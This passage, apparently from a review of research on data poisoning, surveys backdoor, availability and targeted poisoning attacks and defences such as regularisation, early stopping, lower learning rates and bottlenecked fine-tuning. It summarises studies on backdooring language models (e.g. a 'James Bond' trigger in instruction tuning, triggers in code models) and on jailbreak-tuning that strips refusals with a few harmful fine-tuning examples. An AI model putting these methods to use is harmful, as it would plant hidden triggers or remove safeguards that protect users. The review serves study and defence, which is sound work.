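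One likely reason for these failures is that the slope depends on the loss at β = 0. A network trained for longer on clean data is usually more confident in the true label, so the loss on the attacker's label starts higher and has further to fall. In the two-parameter model, this effect is the factor (1 + w)². A steep initial fall also does not guarantee that the loss ends low enough to change the prediction.

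### Does stronger regularisation protect a model?

The researchers advise developers to regularise as much as they can while keeping accuracy acceptable. Other experiments support this for backdoors, but accuracy can fall substantially. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) tested a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. With a weak penalty, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a 110-layer image network trained for 90 epochs with 2% poison. A penalty ten times as strong reduced this to 7%, but accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Granziol also proved, for a simplified model of wide networks, that the penalty always reduces the network's ability to fit training data.

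Most of this protection disappeared with longer training. After 450 epochs under the strong penalty, accuracy had recovered to 79%, but the attack success rate had risen to 71%. This suggests the penalty mainly delayed the backdoor, so a regularisation strength that works at one training length may fail at another.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that stronger regularisation can make a model more vulnerable to availability poisoning. They attacked a linear SVM that classified emails as spam or legitimate, using poison equal to 3% of the clean data. They designed the poison for a victim with regularisation strength λ = 0.09, then kept it fixed while varying the victim's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. Test error generally rose with λ. The victim also discarded emails far from the centre of their class, but this filter does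 not depend on λ, so the rise came from training. At λ = 0.009, test error was below 10% under one attack but 22% under another.

Both findings can hold because the two attacks depend differently on the model's flexibility. A backdoor attack works only if the model learns to respond to the trigger, which strong regularisation can prevent. In an availability attack, the poisoned examples use the same features as the clean ones, such as ordinary words in emails. A flexible model may fit both groups, but a strongly regularised model has to compromise between them, which can increase its errors on clean data.

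The two-parameter model shows the same trade-off. If a penalty keeps v at zero, the poison can only change w, which then ends at 1 − 2p instead of 1. With 1% poison, this change is harmless and the backdoor is gone. But an availability attacker would choose poisoned examples whose effect on the shared parameters does the most damage.

Regularisation does not always make availability attacks worse. Koh and colleagues found that it could help a victim that discards examples with high loss, because some of the poison no longer fitted the model well enough to escape the filter. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that regularisation reduced the damage when the attack took account of how the victim chooses the regularisation strength, λ. Earlier studies had treated λ as fixed. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021)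 illustrates this with logistic regression and a single poisoned point, where the victim chose a much larger λ when the point could do a lot of damage. Koh and colleagues did not let the victim choose a new λ in response to the poison, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Even then, the protection is only partial, as *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) acknowledges, and it can reduce accuracy on clean data. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), strong regularisation made models hard to poison but cut clean accuracy on the targeted class from 99% to 92%. A developer choosing λ therefore has to consider availability attacks as well as backdoors.

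### Which test inputs are easy to poison?

Targeted poisoning has no trigger, so its difficulty depends heavily on the input that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied clean-label attacks on ResNet-18 that poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each attack aimed to make the model give one test image a particular wrong label. Across 900 attacks on images of planes, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

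The researchers looked for ways to predict this difficulty without running an attack. Their first measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for one test input over the whole of clean training:

EPA = number of correct predictions / (M × N)

M is the number of training runs from different random starting points, and N is the number of epochs in each run. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 runs of 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. One picture of a car had an EPA of 0.9988, so only about five predictions were wrong. Almost every network must therefore have classified it correctly from the first epoch. Attacks on this image succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 90% for a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.6775.

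EPA partly measures how early a network learns an input, information that the finished model lacks. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane images that both ended training with over 99% confidence in the correct label. The first group had an average EPA of 0.9955, and attacks succeeded 47% of the time. The second group had an average EPA of 0.9249, equivalent to wrong predictions in about three of the 40 epochs, and attacks succeeded 91% of the time, even though its final confidence was slightly higher.

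EPA requires the true label, so the researchers also tested the share of predictions that go to the most frequent label, whether or not that label is correct. EPA also gives the same score whichever wrong label the attacker wants, so they defined two measures for each pair of an input and a wrong label.

The poisoning distance, δ, starts from a clean model and takes a single gradient step towards giving the test input the wrong label. It is the smallest step size that changes the prediction to that label:

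δ = smallest η > 0 for which the parameters w − η × g give the wrong label

Here w denotes the clean parameters and g is the gradient of the loss on the test input with the wrong label. A real attacker cannot train on the test input directly, so δ is only a proxy for the change the poison has to produce.

The poison budget, τ, is a lower bound on the amount of poison needed to reach the altered parameters from the step that defines δ. Training can settle at those parameters only if the gradients from the poison cancel those from the clean data. Each poisoned example can cancel only a limited amount, so a stronger pull from the clean data requires more poison. The formula multiplies the altered parameters by the average clean gradient, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant that depends on the number of classes. If the result is negative, τ is zero.

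### How well do these predictions work?

EPA separates extreme cases well on CIFAR-10. The researchers took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, and attacked each one with every possible wrong label. For planes, attacks succeeded on average 47% of the time in the high-EPA group and 94% in the low-EPA group. The gap was small for some classes, such as dogs, because 1% poison was enough for most attacks to succeed. When they cut the poison to 0.1%, attacks on dogs succeeded 26% of the time in the high-EPA group and 66% in the low.

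Adding more poison did not fully make up for a difficult target. In another test, increasing the poison from 1% to 5% raised the success rate on high-EPA images only from 64% to 73%, while low-EPA images reached 70% with 0.1% poison.

EPA is a much weaker predictor for ordinary images between these extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.14 for one attack method and −0.51 for another. In a straight-line fit, EPA would explain about 2% and 26% of the variation in success. Using the most frequent prediction instead of the true label weakened the correlations to −0.10 and −0.39.

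The other two measures, δ and τ, help to compare wrong labels. For each of the ten classes, the researchers identified the easiest and hardest wrong labels to induce. Average δ and average τ were each smaller for the easier label in eight classes, but neither followed this pattern for horses. Values varied widely between images in the same class, so the averages don't show that δ or τ is a reliable guide to a single attack. But among images with similar EPA, δ and τ distinguished easy targets from hard ones better than EPA did.

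On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, EPA did not consistently predict difficulty. In one test, attacks succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA images and only 25% on low-EPA images, the reverse of the expected order. An earlier version of the work, *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), reported 19% and 81% respectively for the same test. The researchers now attribute the failure to underfitting, since there are only 500 training images per class. They also used eight clean runs instead of 100, which makes EPA less precise. The evidence for EPA still comes mainly from CIFAR-10, so it needs testing on more large datasets.

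### What each measure needs and misses

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss trajectory | A training run on poisoned data and knowledge of which examples are poisoned | Whether the trigger works on new inputs |
| Backdoor slope from the formula | A clean model, sample poison and the inverse Hessian | The effect of larger weights on the poison; unreliable in deep networks |
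| Backdoor slope from two runs | One clean run and one run with known poison at reduced weight | Large differences in attack success between deep networks |
| EPA | Many clean training runs and the target's true label | Backdoors and the attacker's choice of wrong label |
| Poisoning distance | A clean model | The difference between one direct step and training on real poison |
| Poison budget | A clean model and the clean training data | How much poison is sufficient, since it gives only a lower bound |

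The measures also differ greatly in how much computation they require. On CIFAR-10, computing δ for all nine wrong labels required one clean model and took 1.3 seconds per image. Computing τ took about 30 seconds, whereas EPA required 100 training runs. Two other measures, the number of epochs until the poison's loss falls below a threshold and the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, also require known poison.

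A developer who knows of no attack can still estimate a backdoor slope by inventing a trigger, but the estimate applies only to that trigger and the clean dataset used. Clarke and colleagues warn that judging training examples in isolation can underestimate the behaviour that a whole dataset produces. The developer would therefore have to repeat the measurement after changing the clean data, even if the suspected poison stayed the same.

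## Do poisons that are learned faster do more damage?

In one study of 25 availability attacks, image classifiers tended to reach a lower peak accuracy when trained on poisoned data that they fit quickly than on data that they fit slowly. This may mostly reflect the strength of the poisons, since a strong poison is both easy to fit and harmful. Later experiments show more clearly how the damage develops during training, but most have not repeated the comparison between fitting speed and damage.

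### Data that is meant to be unlearnable

These attacks make a small change to every image in a training set and leave the labels correct. A model trained on the altered images does well on them but fails on ordinary ones. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples and propose them mainly as a way to protect data. A photographer, who is the attacker in this case, could alter pictures before publishing them so that a company that collects them without permission trains a useless model.

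*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 studies, describes two ways an attacker can use a model's training error to compute the changes to images. The attacker sums the loss L(θ; x + δ, y) over all the images, where x is an image, y is its label, δ is the change to the image and θ is the parameters of a substitute model.

- Error-minimising noise: choose δ and θ together to make the total loss as small as possible.
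- Error-maximising noise: choose δ to make the total loss as large as possible, even after training has chosen θ to reduce it.

Error-minimising noise adds a pattern that makes the label easy to predict, so the loss can approach zero before the model has learned what the objects look like. Error-maximising noise can make a picture of a cat resemble a dog to the substitute model while the label remains "cat". A model trained on many such pictures links real dog features to the wrong label, and its accuracy can fall below random guessing.

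Synthetic poisons need no substitute model. The attacker draws a random pattern for each class and adds it to every image in that class.

### The 25 poisons

In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) made 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10: nine with error-maximising noise, two with error-minimising noise and 14 with synthetic patterns. In all but three, the poison changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 100 epochs, using SGD with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1 that fell to 0.01 at epoch 50. These settings were the same for every version, so any difference in learning speed came from the data.

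They measured speed by the first epoch after which the training loss was below 0.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 61% for the correct label. They measured damage by peak test accuracy, the highest accuracy on clean test images at any point in the 100 epochs. A victim who saves the model after every epoch can keep the best one, so a poison that ruins only the final model is easy to defeat.

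The networks that reached the loss threshold sooner had lower peak accuracy. The researchers show this correlation in a scatter plot but give no coefficient. These are some of their accuracy results:

| Poison | Type | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coloured patches | Synthetic | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 16 coloured patches | Synthetic | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| One noise pattern per class | Error-minimising | 33.2% | 19.2% |
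| Separate noise for each image | Error-minimising | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| 100-step attack | Error-maximising | 45.0% | 11.6% |
| 250-step attack | Error-maximising | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| Random colour for each pixel | Synthetic | 66.6% | 11.6% |
| Colour shift | Error-maximising | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The 250-step attack produced the worst final model, with an accuracy of 8.15%, but a victim who stopped training at epoch 8 would have had a model about seven times as accurate. Random per-pixel noise also appeared very damaging at the end of training, although the network had earlier classified two-thirds of the test images correctly. The pattern of four patches did the most damage when measured by peak accuracy.

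Across all 25 poisons, the correlation between peak and final accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.62. Most of this comes from five weak poisons that left final accuracy above 60%. Among the other 20, the correlation is only about 0.07, so final accuracy barely predicts how well a victim could do by stopping early.

More computation did not reliably make a better poison either. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) notes that ordinary adversarial noise made in 20 steps fails to mislead networks during training, but using more steps does not always help. In the 2022 experiments, going from 100 steps to 250 weakened the poison, raising peak accuracy from 45.0% to 57.3%. Another attack fooled four already trained networks on 91% of images on average, yet a network trained on its images still ended at 80% accuracy.

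Peak accuracy is a best case for the victim, who needs some clean images to identify the most accurate model. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained a network on images with random class noise. It scored 100% on held-out images with the same noise and about 10% on clean ones. A company that set aside part of its poisoned scraped data for testing would see no reason to stop training early.

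### Does the speed cause the damage?

Every image in these experiments was poisoned, so the researchers could not compare the loss on poisoned images with the loss on clean ones. They measured how quickly the network fit the whole altered dataset, and that speed depends on the real task as well as the noise. If the noise is weak, the network has to learn the real task to fit the data, which takes longer and also produces a more accurate model.

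A version of the earlier two-parameter model shows how strength alone could produce the correlation. Suppose every example has a task feature of size 1 and a poison feature of size a, both pointing to the correct label. Each parameter reduces the same error, so learning one feature leaves less for the other to explain. With learning rate η,

time constant = 1 / (η × (1 + a²))

final contribution of the task feature = 1 / (1 + a²)

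At a learning rate of 0.01, a poison of size 0.1 gives a time constant of 99 steps and a task contribution of 0.99. A poison of size 3 gives a time constant of 10 steps and a task contribution of 0.1, which might be too small to classify noisy real images reliably. The stronger poison is learned faster and does more harm, just as stronger backdoor triggers are often learned faster, but the speed does not cause the harm. As in the earlier model, a lower learning rate would lengthen the time constants without changing the task contributions.

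Some of the 2022 results go against the general trend. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that networks generally learned patch patterns faster as the number of patches increased. Over the same range, the patterns did less damage, with peak accuracy rising from 24.5% with 16 patches to 33.2% with 64, 44.3% with 128 and 66.6% with a separate colour for each pixel. Low-frequency patterns, which are smooth waves of colour, better support the claim that poisons learned faster do more damage. Adding finer waves generally slowed learning, and the finest set had a peak accuracy of 76.0%.

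The measure of speed is also coarse. The researchers describe the threshold of 0.5 as arbitrary, and a different one could change the order of the poisons. Nearly 85% of the 25 poisons crossed the 0.5 threshold by epoch 10, so about 21 poisons share only ten possible speeds. One epoch is about 391 updates, enough to hide large differences among the fastest poisons. All the results come from one dataset and one architecture, and many of the poisons are close variants, so the 25 poisons are not independent tests.

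The correlation is still useful to someone designing a poison, because they can train a network for only a few epochs and take a low training loss as a sign that peak accuracy will be low. Showing that speed itself matters would require changing how fast a network learns while keeping the poison the same.

### Changing the speed of training

Zhu, Yu and Gao came close to such a test by training on the same poisoned data at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random class noise had a final accuracy of 11% at the usual rate of 0.1, and its highest accuracy at any rate and epoch was 79%. Even at 0.0001, which is too low to learn clean CIFAR-10 properly, networks fitted the poisoned images completely.

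Slower training raised peak accuracy, but the low learning rate may only have made an early stage of learning visible, as with the pretrained image network discussed earlier. The comparison between 11% and 79% also combines the effects of the learning rate and early stopping.

The poisons ranked in a similar order in these experiments as in 2022. ResNet-18's accuracy peaked at 32% with four patches, 41% and 49% with two kinds of error-minimising noise, 62% with error-maximising noise and 79% with random class noise. With four patches, it also peaked low on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, at 13%. But the damage depended on the architecture. Random class noise reduced ResNet-18 to 11%, while DenseNet-121, another image network, ended at 81%.

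Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, changed how fast separate layers learned. Their ResNet-18 had improved on both altered and clean images for about three epochs, but then its accuracy jumped on the altered images and collapsed on the clean ones. To find which layers were responsible, they copied either the early or the late layers from a cleanly trained network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on poisoned data. The network with the copied early layers did better, which suggests that the poison does much of its damage by changing the basic features that later layers use.

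Their defence monitors how tightly the network's internal representations cluster by class, because very tight clusters are a sign that it is learning the noise. When the clusters become too tight, the training program returns to the previous saved model and lowers the learning rate, starting with the early layers. Across six architectures, average accuracy under error-minimising noise rose from 21.5% to 63.4%. On clean data, the method reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 78.6%, although the researchers recovered the lost accuracy by adding colour changes and a further round of training.

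This is better evidence for an effect of training speed than the original correlation, because the poison stayed the same. However, the method also discards bad updates by going back to earlier models, so slower learning may not be the only reason it works. Regularisation did not have the same effect. In one test, increasing the penalty on large parameters a hundredfold left accuracy at 22% to 24%.

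An attacker has to poison almost all of the data to do as much damage as in the 2022 study. In Dang and colleagues' ordinary training runs, accuracy was 20% when every image had error-minimising noise, but 84% when one-fifth of the images were clean and 91% when two-fifths were.

### What the network still knows

Test accuracy can exaggerate how much a poisoned network has lost. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) kept the features of poisoned networks fixed and retrained only the final layer on 5,000 clean images. A network trained on error-maximising noise then reached an accuracy of up to 70%, compared with 36% for a network with random features. The poisoned network's features had continued to improve throughout training even though its test accuracy was very low. With random class noise, the best accuracy was 67%, but the useful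 features appeared only in the first epochs and later training damaged them. Class-wise error-minimising noise left almost no useful features, and the best accuracy was 34%, close to that of random features.

Fast and slow poisons may therefore do different kinds of damage, which a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish. Error-maximising noise seems to leave useful features in place but connect them to the wrong labels, while other noise prevents the network from learning those features or overwrites them.

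In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) warn against inferring causes from rises and falls in accuracy. They instead measured how much the training loss could change when one layer's parameters moved a small distance. Their "unlearnable distance" is the average number of parameters with a large effect on the loss during poisoned training, divided by the number during clean training. A low value means that little of the network is still learning.

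This measure does not track damage consistently either. A poison that alters a single pixel had a distance of 0.16 on CIFAR-10, where the trained network's accuracy was 12%. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the same method had a distance of 1.43, although accuracy was 3%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the dataset and model matter as well as the poison. In a small linear classifier, they also saw training approach the solution for clean data and then move away from it, much as accuracy rises and then falls in larger networks.

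### Pretrained classifiers

Most of these experiments started from random parameters. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 gave 84% accuracy. Error-minimising noise reduced this only to 62%, and another established method only to 83%. Accuracy on the training and test images rose together, so the network was learning the real task as it fitted the poisoned data.

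Replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, lowered test accuracy. This fits the earlier suggestion that pretraining acts like a larger task feature. If the task and poison features are both of size 3, the task contributes half of the output instead of a tenth. A poison that a new network would fit first may then have little advantage.

Attackers can adapt to pretraining. The same study introduced a poison whose noise is trained to push images towards wrong classes even when a pretrained model recognises them. The poison reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 14%.

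### Image generators

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate and the length of training in an image generator. Textual inversion teaches a generator a new object from a few pictures by training the numerical representation of one new word, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ten objects with five pictures each. They scored the generated images by their similarity to the clean originals, so higher scores are better.

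One poison raises the generator's loss and another lowers it. A third makes the generator's compressed version of each picture resemble an unrelated image. The scores below are for a constant learning rate:

| Training pictures | Steps | Rate 0.00005 | Rate 0.0005 | Rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Clean | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Loss-raising poison | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
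| Loss-raising poison | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated-image poison | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated-image poison | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Loss-lowering poison | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Loss-lowering poison | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

For the first two poisons, training for 1,000 steps gave results almost as bad as training for 10,000, and the researchers conclude that early stopping cannot avoid the poison. A higher learning rate improved results on clean pictures but slightly worsened them under these two poisons. The loss-lowering poison behaved more like clean data, so a higher rate usually helped.

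The apparent harm from higher learning rates is weak evidence, because a score of about 0.1 means the generator has learned almost nothing about the object. Even clean pictures scored only 0.11 after 1,000 steps at the lowest rate when that rate also declined during training. Poisoned scores that start this low have little room to fall. A second measure of image quality also worsened slightly at higher rates, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A brief early peak like those in the classifiers is still possible, because there are no results from before step 1,000.

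The generator learns by removing artificial noise from pictures, and changing which noise levels it trained on helped more than changing how long it trained. The loss-raising poison has most of its effect at low and moderate noise levels. Training only on the noisiest 30% of the range raised the score under this poison from 0.10 to 0.28, but lowered the score on clean pictures from 0.44 to 0.39.

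## Do a lower learning rate and shorter training keep poison out?

A lower learning rate or shorter training can keep out a backdoor that the model would learn after its main task, which is often the order when developers fine-tune a pretrained language model. Neither helps much when the model learns the backdoor first. Both can also reduce accuracy, and a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing whether the data contain poison.

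### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

Zhu and colleagues saw that RoBERTa learned to classify film reviews before it learned the trigger, and they based a defence on this order. They call the first stage moderate fitting and the second overfitting. To keep the model in the first stage, they train for fewer epochs, lower the learning rate or limit the part of the model that training can change. The defence doesn't require the developer to inspect the data for poison.

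They tested these methods on film reviews, news items and a collection of hateful and offensive posts. One attack inserted meaningless words, and another rewrote each text to fit a particular grammatical structure. In most cases, cutting training from ten epochs to one or two, or lowering the learning rate, made the attack much less successful and had little effect on accuracy on clean data.

Zhu and colleagues expected the two changes to be roughly interchangeable, because both reduce how far the parameters move in total. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of that distance. Their results for film reviews with a whole sentence as the trigger allow a check:

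| Learning rate (millionths) | Epochs | Rate × epochs | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 35.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 60.8% | 91.6% |

Runs with the same product had similar clean accuracy. This suggests that a lower learning rate works mainly by leaving training less complete, as expected if the rate has little effect on the order in which the model learns. Lowering the rate protected the model less well than stopping early, but the researchers report no error bars, so chance may explain part of the difference. Neither method did much to weaken the attack until clean accuracy had fallen by three or four points, and even then the backdoor worked on at least a third of the triggered reviews.

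### Limiting what training can change

Developers often fine-tune a model by freezing its original parameters and training a much smaller set of new ones. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the new parameters form two thin matrices for each large weight matrix, and the model adds their product to the original. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, two thin matrices of width 8 together have 16,000 entries, compared with a million in the original. Another method inserts small trainable layers, called adapters, between the frozen ones.

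Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA and adapters did not defend well against backdoors. They argue that LoRA restricts the change to each matrix separately. A language model has many such matrices, and the changes to them can still combine in enough independent ways to encode both the task and the trigger. The researchers therefore linked all the new parameters through one global bottleneck. They put the parameters into a single long list V and generated it from a short list of trained numbers E:

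V = B × σ(A × E)

Here A and B are trained layers and σ is a nonlinear function. A reduces E to a few numbers, sometimes only one, and B expands these into the full list. The width of the bottleneck is the number of values that A produces.

Narrowing this bottleneck was very effective against word triggers in film reviews. Reducing an adapter's width from 32 to 4 lowered the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

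It is doubtful that this works by limiting the model's capacity, though. Training also adjusts B, which has at least one entry for every parameter in V. Even a bottleneck of width 1 can therefore produce any list V, as long as the number in the middle is not zero. What the bottleneck does change is the path that training takes. If the numbers in the middle are z₁ to z_d, and g is the gradient for one parameter in V, then one step of SGD on B changes that parameter by

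−η × g × (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)

If these numbers are similar in size, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cuts the change to an eighth of its size. Updates to A and E complicate this estimate, but the bottleneck may work largely as a lower learning rate.

Zhu and colleagues' results on a poison-free mix of film reviews and a few news items fit this interpretation. With a bottleneck of width 1, accuracy was 92.2% on reviews and 71.2% on news. Ordinary fine-tuning at their lowest learning rate gave almost the same accuracy, 91.9% on reviews and 69.1% on news. With a bottleneck of width 32, or a learning rate ten times as high, accuracy on news was at least 93%.

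The news items were legitimate data, so this experiment also shows that settings which keep a model from learning rare poison can keep it from learning a rare but useful task. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss this.

### Triggers that get through

Fewer epochs and a lower learning rate did little against the grammar trigger in news items. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting changed the items so much that RoBERTa could learn the trigger easily, which is what the linear model predicts for a strong trigger.

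Rewriting film reviews in the style of the Bible also produced a backdoor that was hard to prevent. Training for one epoch instead of ten reduced the attack success rate only from 86% to 62%. Ten epochs at one-fortieth of the learning rate reduced it to 42%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.8%. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the backdoor, because even a clean model may misclassify a review written in biblical language.

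Zhu and colleagues report lower attack success rates with their defence than with four others, across four kinds of trigger. The grammar trigger in film reviews succeeded 42% of the time against their defence, compared with 86% to 93% against the others. However, they used different settings for different attacks. The result for the sentence trigger came from a bottleneck of width 1, and the result for biblical style came from the lowest learning rate. With the bottleneck, the biblical-style attack would have succeeded 61% of the time instead of 42%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the best setting for it.

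Studies also disagree about whether models learn the backdoor or the task first, even with simple triggers. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, on the same film reviews with the same four meaningless words as triggers. The model learned the backdoor faster than the task. The researchers explain this by arguing that neural networks tend to learn smooth relationships between input and output before ones that change sharply, and that the backdoor relationship is smoother than the task's.

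Different measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers, while the BERT study measured how far the model's outputs were from their targets. In BERT, this error fell gradually for the task, while for the backdoor it fluctuated at first and then fell quickly. A model can classify most clean reviews correctly long before it fits all of them closely, so it could start learning the trigger after the task and still finish learning it first. Early stopping needs only a period when the model does well on the task and the backdoor does not yet work.

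The BERT study's defence is designed to make the model learn the task first. It combines a modified form of LoRA with a few dozen trusted examples that guide each update. This reduced the average attack success rate to below 15% on several datasets.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions, so that a language model learns to follow new instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether poison in some of these tasks would affect others. They fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, for judging whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. Across five of the datasets, they added a total of 100 negative texts that contained the trigger, the name "James Bond", and were labelled as positive.

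The researchers then tested the model on 13 tasks that were not in its training data. After ten epochs, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Its accuracy on ordinary texts was unaffected.

Accuracy rose much faster than the poison's effect during training, which the researchers attribute to the poisoned examples being outliers. The backdoor developed mostly between the third and sixth epochs. They compared two ways of limiting it:

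| Training | Triggered texts misclassified | Loss of validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs, learning rate 0.00001 | 92.8% | None (baseline) |
| Two epochs, learning rate 0.00001 | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Ten epochs, learning rate 0.000001 | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping early, after two epochs, led the model to learn less of the poison and more of the task than lowering the learning rate did, even though the lower rate moved the parameters only half as far by the rough measure used above. Early stopping also protected better than a low rate in the sentence-trigger results. But Wan and colleagues saw some variation between training runs, so a difference of 8.5 points in the poison's effect is weak evidence that one method is better.

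### Poison that removes safeguards

Some attackers use fine-tuning to make a language model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Several companies let customers fine-tune their models on data that the customers supply, and a customer can hide harmful examples among harmless ones. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) studied how this attack depends on training settings in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

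Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50 or 100 were harmful. The researchers combined these four poisoning rates with five learning rates and tested the models after each of five epochs, which gives 100 combinations for each model and attack. An automatic grader scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully useful).

Harmfulness generally increased with the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Every attack had little effect when all three were low and came close to the maximum harmfulness when all three were high. The attacks differed mainly between these extremes. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone produced low scores that hardly changed with the learning rate or the number of epochs. Faster or longer training therefore did not remove the safeguards without harmful examples.

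These results don't show that a low learning rate is a good defence, because the scores measure only harmfulness. A model that has barely changed may not have learned the customer's legitimate task either. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning at lower learning rates required more poisoned examples to produce a backdoor, so more poison can offset a lower rate.

The number of epochs also matters less once the model has learned the behaviour. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 with 0.5% poison and a backdoor trigger, and its harmfulness scores after three, four and five epochs were 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25. For three other attacks, the score rose between the third and fourth epochs and then fell slightly.

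### Batch size

Batch size affects how many updates a model receives in each epoch. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on three models that summarise computer code (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART). They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 Java functions. In the poisoned functions, the trigger was added code or an added comment that did not change what the function did, and the summary was a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker.

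With ten poisoned functions, or 0.1% of the data, the average attack success rate was over 80% at a batch size of 1 but under 5% at a batch size of 32. The researchers argue that clean examples dilute the effect of a poisoned example in a larger batch, whereas in a batch of 1 it is the only example.

Larger batches also meant far fewer updates. With 10,000 examples and ten epochs, a batch size of 1 gives 100,000 updates, while a batch size of 32 gives about 3,130. The study's standard learning rate was 0.00005, and it does not describe raising the rate for larger batches. Under SGD at a fixed rate, going from a batch size of 1 to 32 also reduces each example's contribution to an update to 1/32 of what it was. Clean examples would have less effect too, but a model needs less further training to perform a task it has already learned than to learn the trigger.

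The quality of the summaries suggests that undertraining was part of the cause. Wang and colleagues used BLEU-4 to score how closely the summaries matched human-written ones. At a batch size of 32, PLBART scored only 2.7, compared with 18.3 for a clean model trained at the standard batch size of 1. PLBART had barely learned to summarise code, so its resistance to the backdoor was of little use. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ lost much less quality, scoring above 17 compared with about 19 for clean models. A larger batch might be a useful defence for these two, but an experiment would have to match the number of updates or adjust the learning rate to separate the effect of batch size from that of shorter training.

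The same study shows that the effect of early stopping depends on the amount of poison. With five poisoned functions, the backdoor hardly worked in CodeT5 and PLBART during the first three epochs. When 5% of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded over 99% of the time after one epoch, so even stopping after the first epoch could not have prevented them.

Longer training sometimes weakened a backdoor. With five poisoned functions and a fixed line of code as the trigger, the attack on CodeT5+ succeeded over 90% of the time after four epochs but only about 25% of the time after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model had by then memorised the five functions as a whole and no longer responded to the trigger in new code.

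### Optimisers

The linear model predicts that Adam learns a weak, rare trigger sooner, relative to the task, than SGD does. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes real models easier to poison. Most comparisons change the learning rate or another setting along with the optimiser.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) concluded that image networks trained with SGD were significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, but its detailed results are mixed. It tested two targeted attacks: feature collision, which makes poisoned images resemble the target image in the network's internal representation, and convex polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in that representation.

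| Pretraining | Feature collision success | Convex polytope success |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup, for which the researchers name Adam | 92% | 88% |
| Adam with normalisation and augmentation | 42% | 37% |
| SGD with normalisation and augmentation | 51% | 12% |

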